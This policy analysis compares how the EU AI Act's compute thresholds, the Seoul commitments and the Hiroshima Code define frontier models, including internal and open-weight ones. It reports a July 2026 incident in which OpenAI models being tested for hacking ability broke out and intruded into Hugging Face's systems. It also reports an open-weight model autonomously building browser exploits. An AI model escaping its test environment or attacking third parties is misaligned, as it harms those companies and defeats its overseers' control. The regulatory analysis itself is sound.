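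A new ability also gives more reason for worry than a familiar one. By the time a developer reaches last year's frontier, other companies have tested models at that level and outsiders have seen how people misuse them, so the developer can learn from both. If a rule demanded the same work from every developer, much of that work would go to known risks.

Outsiders cannot check whether a model meets a relative definition that has no scale or margin. A Seoul signatory could say that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and a critic could reply that it comes within 10 points of them on a benchmark. Both could be right, because the commitments do not specify how close a model must be. The company could also pick the benchmarks that show its model furthest behind. The EU's capability test has a similar problem, but the Commission can demand evidence from a provider and overrule the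 provider's claim.

A more serious objection is that a model does not become less dangerous because someone releases a better one. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best proprietary models on cybersecurity. Yet when Epoch AI's researchers tested it offline, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. Bogaart and colleagues explain that the model used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but users had not yet received, to work out how to attack the unpatched browsers. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

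Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. It could argue that GLM-5.3 is not frontier AI on a strict reading of "match or exceed", and that the commitments therefore do not apply to the model.

Supporters of relative definitions can answer that a model's danger also depends partly on how it compares with other models. If software companies have stronger models than attackers do, they can find and fix flaws first. But that argument does not cover cases like the Firefox test, where the fixes already existed. A stronger model at the software company would not have protected users who were still waiting for the update.

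One remedy is to keep a model in scope once it has entered, however many others overtake it. Another is to add a fixed threshold, as the EU did. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the end of March 2025, eight months after its release, the model had fallen more than 15 points behind the leader, and it is now 45 points behind. A Seoul signatory could reasonably stop treating it as frontier AI, but the EU still presumes it is a systemic-risk model.

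## Whether 10^25 FLOP picks out the most capable models

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to quickly identify models as capable as the most advanced ones. It can wrongly include models far behind the frontier or miss models close to it.

*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main scholarly case for using compute. A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the planned design and amount of data before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The estimate takes little work, and a cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that, on optimistic assumptions, renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million.

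Models trained with more compute have also been more capable, at least on average. A language model's average error in predicting text, called the loss, falls predictably as developers use more compute in pre-training. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that show this pattern. Compute is less closely related to useful abilities, giving some guidance to a model's average results over many tasks but not reliably predicting its results on any single task.

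### Models above the threshold

Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, which appears to be its latest count. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers announced about two more a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that pace, the total would now be close to 70.

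The 33 models came from 12 developers, which is within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the EU's safety chapter had in mind. But Epoch AI was not trying to list the models the AI Act covers. It included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and did not consider whether a model was available in the EU.

The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and it listed another 22 models that were probably, but not certainly, below the threshold. When developers had published too little, it sometimes estimated a model's compute from its benchmark results. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates are not evidence that high compute goes with high capability, because Epoch AI assumed that link to make them.

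Some models above the threshold are now far from the frontier. GPT-4 has an ECI score of 126.2, almost 48 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Developers withdraw old models, so many of these will create little work for regulators. New models of modest ability matter more, because training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP keeps getting cheaper. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If rental prices have followed, the training run that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would now cost about $2.6 million.

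### Forecasts and moving thresholds

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how many models will pass a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP. It projects the size of each year's largest training run from investment, hardware prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that other models will be spread below the largest run in much the same pattern as since 2010, and draws samples to estimate how many will pass 10^26 FLOP.

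| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that set records or have a very large number of users, and it counts all models built on the same base as one. A regulator that counted each version separately would have more models to oversee.

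With less than a month to go until 2027, the median forecast of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP looks too high, although this is uncertain without a recent count. In June 2025, Epoch AI had numerical estimates above 10^26 for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest runs have likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but that doesn't establish how many models have. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26, so for the forecast to be right, other developers would have had to train nearly all of the 30.

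Erben and colleagues expected the EU's fixed threshold to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and suggested raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They also proposed an alternative threshold that would stay at a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest known training run.

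A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models much steadier. Epoch AI found that, in a typical past year, about three notable models used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Its median forecast for 2030 is 11 such models that year, compared with a cumulative total of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP.

The drawback is that coverage would depend on whichever developer uses the most compute. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's June 2025 list, only six would have stayed above it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok-3 and trained with about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been excluded. One very large and perhaps inefficient training run could therefore release other companies from their duties without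 making their models any safer.

### Capable models below the threshold

The best evidence that a 10^25 FLOP threshold can miss a leading model is o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024, six weeks after the AI Act entered into force. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 136.6, well above the 130.0 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model when the Act entered into force. o1-mini was a small model, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP.

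| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Probably below 10^25 FLOP | 136.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | Roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 130.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 130.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | About 129 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 128.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 126.2 |

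The figure for Google's Gemma 3 is based on the assumption that Google trained it on as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A model with 27 billion parameters would need about 62 trillion tokens, four times as many, to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the assumption doesn't have to be accurate to place Gemma 3 below that threshold.

Gemma 3 and o1-mini illustrate different problems. When Google released Gemma 3, it was about 12 points behind the leader, OpenAI's o1, so few people would have called it one of the most advanced models. The oddity is that Llama 3.1 405B, which is no better, is presumed to carry systemic risk and Gemma 3 is not. In contrast, o1-mini was at the frontier, and the EU's legal test should have covered it on any reading of "most advanced". (The duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.)

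OpenAI designed o1-mini mainly for mathematics, science and programming, which benchmarks test heavily, so its score may overstate its general ability. The EU also counts the compute used to generate a model's practice attempts and private training data. OpenAI has not published those figures for o1-mini, and they could conceivably take its total above 10^25 FLOP.

Part of o1-mini's ability came from reasoning for longer before it answered, which uses compute at run time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that using more run-time compute could make models below a training-compute threshold as powerful as those above it. The effect has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in run-time compute.

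Two older models suggest that smaller mismatches are common. Both were below the EU's threshold but performed like models above it. Epoch AI tested its backwards method, which estimates training compute from benchmark results, on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. The model took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. For a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25.

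Comparisons for 2026 are harder because few leading developers publish the figures needed to calculate compute. Z.ai used about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model for GLM-5. A newer version, GLM-5.3, is the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and built the working attacks on Firefox described earlier. The names suggest, but don't prove, that both versions use the same base model. If they do, GLM-5.3 would exceed the threshold only if later training added more than about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half of what the base model took. Z.ai may therefore have no duty to notify the Commission about GLM-5.3, even though the model can break into an up-to-date browser.

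### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep reaching the same capability with less compute by improving algorithms, training methods and data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

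The highest estimate, about 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several levels of capability, the author found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to see how fast the compute needed fell. The author then averaged the results using subjective weights.

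That average is sensitive to a few extreme cases. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author prefers the median for this reason, and some of the capability levels discussed imply a 16- to 26-fold fall instead. The author also left out proprietary models whose compute is unknown, but expects that this made the estimate too low.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take

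10^25 ÷ r²

in two years' time.

| Yearly improvement (r) | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match today's 10^25 FLOP model in two years with a quarter of the compute. At tenfold a year, the matching model would need 10^23 FLOP, which is the Commission's criterion for counting as general-purpose. At 60-fold, it would fall far below that criterion, and its provider might assume that neither tier applied.

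GPT-4 and Gemma 3, which Google released two years later, provide a rough check. Gemma 3 scores higher with about an eighth of the compute, if the estimate above is right. An eightfold reduction over two years is nearly threefold a year, and the true rate must be somewhat faster because Gemma 3 is the better model. This one comparison cannot rule out a much higher rate, because Google may not have been the most efficient developer at the time.

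Algorithmic progress may also be slower for small training runs than for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design to the transformer and, later, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more at larger scales. A developer working with 10^24 FLOP may therefore have gained less than the usual yearly figures suggest, and progress could slow if training runs stop growing.

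Estimates from direct comparisons vary just as widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated how much capability rose each year among models trained with similar amounts of compute. Its highest estimate was 16 times its lowest. A regulator could reasonably conclude from these studies that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling fast, but could not use them to calculate next year's threshold.

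*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments will have to lower their thresholds as efficiency improves if they want to keep covering models at a fixed level of danger, and that compute would stop being a workable basis for regulation if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The EU instead compares a model with the most advanced ones available, which keep improving too. The 10^25 FLOP threshold would therefore miss today's leading models only if developers could get close to the current frontier, and not just match older models, with less compute than that. Whether they can depends on how much compute the frontier models themselves use.

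### What Anthropic disclosed about its 2026 models

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He gave no totals for individual models and did not say what the figure included.

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Had Anthropic followed that trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in June 2024, its models would have reached 9 × 10^26 FLOP by June 2026. Most of them apparently used less than a ninth of that.

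Anthropic had expected training compute to grow faster. In early 2025, it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a quotation published by the software developer Simon Willison.

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken less than 1% of that at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million. Anthropic must have used most of its computing for other purposes, such as serving customers and running experiments, which do not count toward a model's total.

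OpenAI had already made a similar choice when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. A larger run would have taken longer, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary. McCandlish's word "most" also leaves room for larger models. An outside estimate on the LessWrong page for *My picture of the present in AI* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, based on the chips the company probably had, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

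Based on the disclosure, the EU threshold of 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommended would have excluded most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier. Laws elsewhere that use 10^26 have the same weakness. The number of models excluded depends on what McCandlish counted. If the figure covered only pre-training, some models might exceed 10^26 once Anthropic added the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data, which the EU requires developers to count.

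McCandlish's statement is less conclusive for 10^25, because a model below 10^26 can be above or below 10^25. The smallest Claude models may well be below it, but the larger ones are probably above it, since Epoch AI's estimates for Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 range from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. The EU's threshold therefore probably covered the Claude models that mattered most.

But the disclosure also means that some frontier models are less than a factor of ten above the EU's threshold, so another developer could match them from below it fairly soon. For a leading model that used C FLOP, the wait is

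months = 12 × log(C ÷ 10^25) ÷ log(r)

where r is again the yearly improvement in efficiency.

| Compute used by the leading model | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 months | 7 months | 3 months |

At recent rates, a model 13 months behind the leader is about 15 points behind on the ECI. If a frontier model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a rival below the EU's threshold could match it within 13 months at any of the estimated rates of improvement. If the frontier model used 10^26 FLOP, the rival would need an improvement of more than about eightfold a year, which is faster than most of the estimates. So the 10^25 threshold still works fairly well for 2026, but it would start to miss important models if leading developers kept their training runs at the present size. If their runs returned to fivefold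 growth, the larger problem would again be that the threshold covers too many models.

### The argument over compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the main case against the thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker was then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere. Like Heim and Koessler, Hooker wrote in mid-2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared.

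Hooker's central evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Cohere's own 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily beat BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion. Hooker argued that cleaner data and better training methods were replacing scale, and that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level of compute.

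These examples were weaker evidence about compute than they seemed. They compared numbers of parameters, and a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. They also showed new models beating old ones, which is expected as efficiency improves. But o1-mini is a much better example than any of Hooker's, because it probably used less compute than the leading models of its time and still beat them. OpenAI's choice with GPT-5 and Anthropic's disclosure support the same conclusion.

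Hooker was less accurate about how many models the EU's threshold would affect, expecting only a handful when it took effect. Epoch AI had already found 33 above it two months before the duties began to apply. Hooker also complained that laws did not specify how to count FLOP, which was fair in 2024, but the Commission's guidelines have since addressed much of this.

Hooker proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, and an index combining several measures of risk. The number of models covered would depend heavily on which ones a regulator counted. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable. The top 5% would be 16 models on the wider count and 8 on the narrower one. A developer planning a training run in January would also have to guess what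 other developers would release by December to know whether its model would be covered.

An index of several measures is easier to defend, and it would address a later criticism by the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025). CERRE observed that the AI Act began with technology-neutral rules for AI systems, and that legislators then added thresholds for models based only on compute. A company can pass 10^25 FLOP by training its model more, while a rival that gets the same result with better data or longer reasoning may stay below the threshold. The Commission already considers several measures when it designates a model.

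Heim and Koessler accepted that compute was a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They therefore defended it only as an initial filter, with closer tests to decide how a developer should respond to any danger. They compared this filter to the first stage of the US Environmental Protection Agency's pollution assessments, which checks a contaminant's concentration before anyone studies the harm in detail.

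Heim and colleagues' practical arguments for using compute still hold up well. Compute remains the only one of the proposed measures that a developer can estimate before training, and the GPT-5 case does not change that. They were less accurate in expecting the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, since o1-mini came out within months. They also recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and never more than about 14%, for the language models they knew of. DeepSeek's R1 exceeded that range in January 2025, and leaving out later training would now omit a growing part of the work that makes models capable. In a 2025 study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, acknowledged that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened.

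The filter argument works well for models above the threshold. If an unremarkable model passes 10^25 FLOP, its provider can try to persuade the Commission to exclude it, and at worst has to assess risks that turn out to be small. The argument works less well for models below the threshold, because they get no closer test. Erben and colleagues answered that the threshold does not need to be perfect, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. But the Commission first has to notice such a model, and the AI Office does not have the staff to examine every new one.

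Heim and Koessler proposed that cruder measures should trigger lighter requirements, which could help here. The EU does nearly the opposite, because a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and take on all the duties of the upper tier. The Commission could instead ask for a short notification with benchmark results at a lower level, such as 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and keep the full duties for models close to the frontier. That would probably require a change to the Act and would mean more paperwork for some smaller developers. But it would have brought in Qwen-2.5 72B and GLM-5, and would give the Commission a way to find future models like o1-mini without waiting for someone to report them.

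## Internal, research and open-weight models

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for models apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market, so a model can fall outside the Act even if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and outperforms every model on sale. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments have no such condition. Both cover development as well as deployment, so they can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

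Developers often use a model internally before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Developers may also keep a model in-house permanently. Researchers commonly assume that the models a company uses internally are its most capable.

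### Reaching the EU market

A developer places a model on the EU market if it supplies the model there as part of a commercial activity, even without charging for it or launching it publicly. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a developer copying a model onto a customer's servers, so a private trial for one company in the EU could be enough. Whether the Act covered Claude Mythos during its limited preview in April 2026 probably depended on whether Anthropic had supplied it to anyone in the EU.

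According to Recital 97, the Act's exclusion for pre-market research models covers only those whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. If a developer's lawyers also use an unreleased model to draft contracts, the model has another purpose and the exclusion no longer applies. Even then, the developer has the Act's duties for models only if it has placed the model on the market.

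Recital 97 also says that the duties should not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, under the Commission's guidelines, a company places a model on the market by using it internally if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

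Some hypothetical uses of an unreleased model show where the line falls.

| Internal use | Essential to a product or service? | Affects rights in the EU? | On the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising staff meetings | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Rejecting job applicants in Dublin | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering dangerous requests to a chatbot sold in the EU | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Designing and running experiments for the next model | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |

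The last case matters most for leading developers. A model that helps researchers plan a few experiments is hardly essential to the resulting product. But if the model writes most of the training code and chooses most of the experiments, the company might be unable to build the product without it. The guidelines do not define "essential", so a developer might not know when its model has become essential.

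### A life cycle that starts before release

Providers of systemic-risk models have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run.

Duties depend on market placement, but they apply during training if the developer intends to sell the model. It then has to notify the Commission and manage risks months before any customer has access. A developer that trains an identical model purely for its own research may have no such duties, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and the guidelines refer to developers training a model "with a view to" placing it there.

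Coverage during training can therefore depend on the developer's plans, which outsiders cannot see and which may change. Suppose a company trains a model for internal research, uses it for a year and then decides to sell it. The company would then have to notify the Commission, but it might have used the model for that year without anyone outside the company examining the risks.

The Commission's broad concept of a model also affects versions that stay in-house. If a developer makes an experimental version from the same pre-training run as a model it already sells, the guidelines treat both as one model. On a literal reading, the experimental version is already on the market even if the developer never releases it.

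The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also deals with internal use. According to Pistillo, its safety chapter requires signatories to report how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

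These promises make internal use part of the risk assessment for models that the Act covers, but they do not settle whether the Act covers a model that exists only internally. The code is a way to comply with the Act, so it cannot widen the Act's scope.

### Competing readings of the Act

On the narrow reading, the Act's duties for models apply only to models that have been placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reaches this reading by combining the Act's definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and market placement. It treats the result as a loophole and suggests that the loophole arose because legislators were thinking of finished models that do not change.

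In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) takes the broader view that the EU AI Act may cover models that developers never release publicly, so companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it. Andrš considers this question especially important for AI systems that could create new versions of themselves, since developers would often use them internally.

Pistillo sets out a detailed route to the same conclusion, through the rules for AI systems:

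1. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, as well as when it supplies it to a customer.
2. Developers rarely use a bare model internally. They connect it to tools and an interface, which makes it part of a system.
3. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

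On this argument, the Act would cover a model that powers an internal coding agent used by staff in a company's Paris office. An agent used only in San Francisco is a harder case, because the definition requires use "in the Union". Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how strictly courts will interpret those words.

This route would cover too much. Nearly all internal use involves some kind of system, so very little would remain of the recital's exemption for purely internal processes. That exemption also applies "in any case", which suggests that it takes priority. The most defensible reading is probably the one in the Commission's guidelines, under which internal use counts only if it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights.

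Pistillo also argues that "commercial activity" could include a company's use of a model in its own business. Pistillo acknowledges that this reading would nearly erase the Act's distinction between placing something on the market and putting it into service. The Act applies to general-purpose models that providers place on the market, but to AI systems that they either place on the market or put into service. If the legislators had wanted to include every model in internal use, they could have referred to putting models into service too.

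Another argument is that if the Act covered internal systems built on specialised models but not those built on general-purpose ones, it would exclude the systems most likely to be dangerous. This is a good reason to change the law, but weaker evidence of what the current wording means.

### Research as a permanent purpose

Article 2(6) of the Act also excludes AI systems and models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development, even after they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development work on a system or model before its release or first use.

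Pistillo thinks a developer can't claim the scientific exclusion for a model just because it does AI research, since Recital 25 distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research and leaves the Act in force for other systems used in research. To clarify the distinction, Pistillo cites REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research under REACH can include trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

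By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the fault would be scientific, while a model that a company uses to make its training runs more efficient would not. The comparison has limits, because the Large Hadron Collider is purely scientific despite its scale, and basic research on today's models may end up in next year's products. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, including privately funded work. A leading developer could still find it hard to show that a large general-purpose model has no purpose except science.

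### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which describes this model as having the "broadest confirmed role". GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

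OpenAI first called the research model "an even more capable pre-release model" and later "an internal-only prototype", as Fortune (2026) reported. It also said the model "was never intended for public release", according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. If OpenAI had been preparing the model for sale in the EU, the Act would already have required the company to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. If OpenAI never planned to release the model, it falls outside the Act on the narrow reading. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes that view.

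The answer could change if OpenAI built the model from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission's guidelines would then treat the two as one model, which would presumably already have been on the market. OpenAI's phrase "comparable in scale" is consistent with either a shared run or a separate one.

The Commission has publicly made a different argument. According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates globally. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer had put an escaped agent into service.

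Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better. A developer supplies a model by giving someone access to it, and losing control of the model doesn't meet that test. The effect on the EU market comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, not from its rule on when the Act applies. The Commission could reasonably say that breaking into another company's computers is no longer testing, but that would only remove an exemption. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had placed the model on the market or put a system into service. Its comparison of the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory is a good reason for regulators to have power over such cases, but it doesn't show that the Act gives them that power.

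The AI Office has a clearer basis for investigating GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called only the other model "pre-release", so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably already on sale. If it was on sale in the EU, OpenAI had duties for it under the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty to report serious incidents extends to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The AI Office could then investigate GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident without first deciding whether the Act covered the unreleased model.

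OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report. An incident involving only unreleased models would be a much harder case for the Commission.

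The date also limits what the Commission can do, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after the incident. It plans to use fines against providers that were not fully compliant on that date, so a fine for a breach that had already ended looks doubtful. It can still examine what companies do now. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission used its first requests for information to ask whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

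The Hiroshima Code almost certainly covered the research model, because OpenAI had developed a system more capable than one of its best commercial models and the Code applies to all stages of the life cycle. In the Code, the G7 asked developers to test in "secure environments" and to pay attention to offensive cyber capabilities. Some of the Code's actions apply only to released models. For example, it calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases", so OpenAI would not have had to publish one for this model. No authority can rule on whether OpenAI followed the Code.

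The Seoul commitments probably covered the model too. OpenAI is a signatory, and the definition of frontier AI in AGORA's copy does not require a model to be released. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early September, so a more capable model would have met most readings of "match or exceed" in July.

It is less certain how much the Seoul commitments required. The promise to assess risks before and during training applies only "as appropriate", and the promise to assess them before deployment might never take effect if a company never plans to deploy the model. The commitments do not define deployment, so it is unclear whether giving a model tools and computers for an internal test would count. But signatories also promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which almost certainly covers at least some testing.

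| Instrument | Did it cover the research model in July 2026? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Yes | Little, because coverage does not depend on release |
| Seoul commitments | Probably | How much risk assessment an undeployed model requires |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Disputed | Whether internal use, a shared pre-training run or an escape amounts to market placement |

EU legislators could remove much of the uncertainty by naming internal use in the Act, as California's legislators did in their law on frontier developers.

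### Open-weight models

A developer that uploads a model for anyone in the EU to download has placed it on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is that developer, not the website that hosts the files. When Z.ai publishes a GLM model through Hugging Face, for example, Z.ai has the provider's duties.

The AI Act exempts providers from some documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. These exemptions do not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk.

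| Duty | Ordinary model, closed | Ordinary model, open-source | Systemic-risk model, open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
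| Assess and reduce systemic risk | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight models may not qualify. Their parameters can be downloaded, but the licence must also let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. A model is disqualified if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies to obtain another licence once they exceed a certain number of users. The developer can ask for credit and, within limits, forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

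The developer also must not make money from access to the model. The Commission includes indirect ways of doing so, such as charging for support that users need to run the model, or offering the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data generally counts as well, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. Developers may sell optional extras, so a company could publish a model freely and sell a premium version with more features without losing the exemptions for the free one.

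The Commission gives two reasons for the exemptions: open models support research and innovation, and publishing the parameters and other information already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to provide. Neither reason shows that a model is safe. Openness might help outside researchers find faults, but it also lets other people remove safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this would achieve much less for an open-weight model than for one that runs only on the provider's servers.

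The upper tier also brings back the documentation duties. Anyone can inspect an open model's parameters, but they do not reveal how the developer trained or tested the model, which the AI Office would need to know to judge the developer's risk assessment. The representative gives the Office someone to contact in the EU, which matters because several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

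Passing 10^25 FLOP therefore changes more for an open-source developer than for a closed one. If GLM-5's total training compute stayed below the threshold and its licence met the conditions, Z.ai would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Above the threshold, Z.ai would also have every other duty in the table. Companies that later modify the model do not normally take on those duties, because few meet the Commission's one-third criterion.

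The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments neither exempt open-weight models nor place special restrictions on them. An open-weight model is covered if it is advanced enough, just like a closed one. Both documents mention protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights", which implies that a developer may choose to release other weights.

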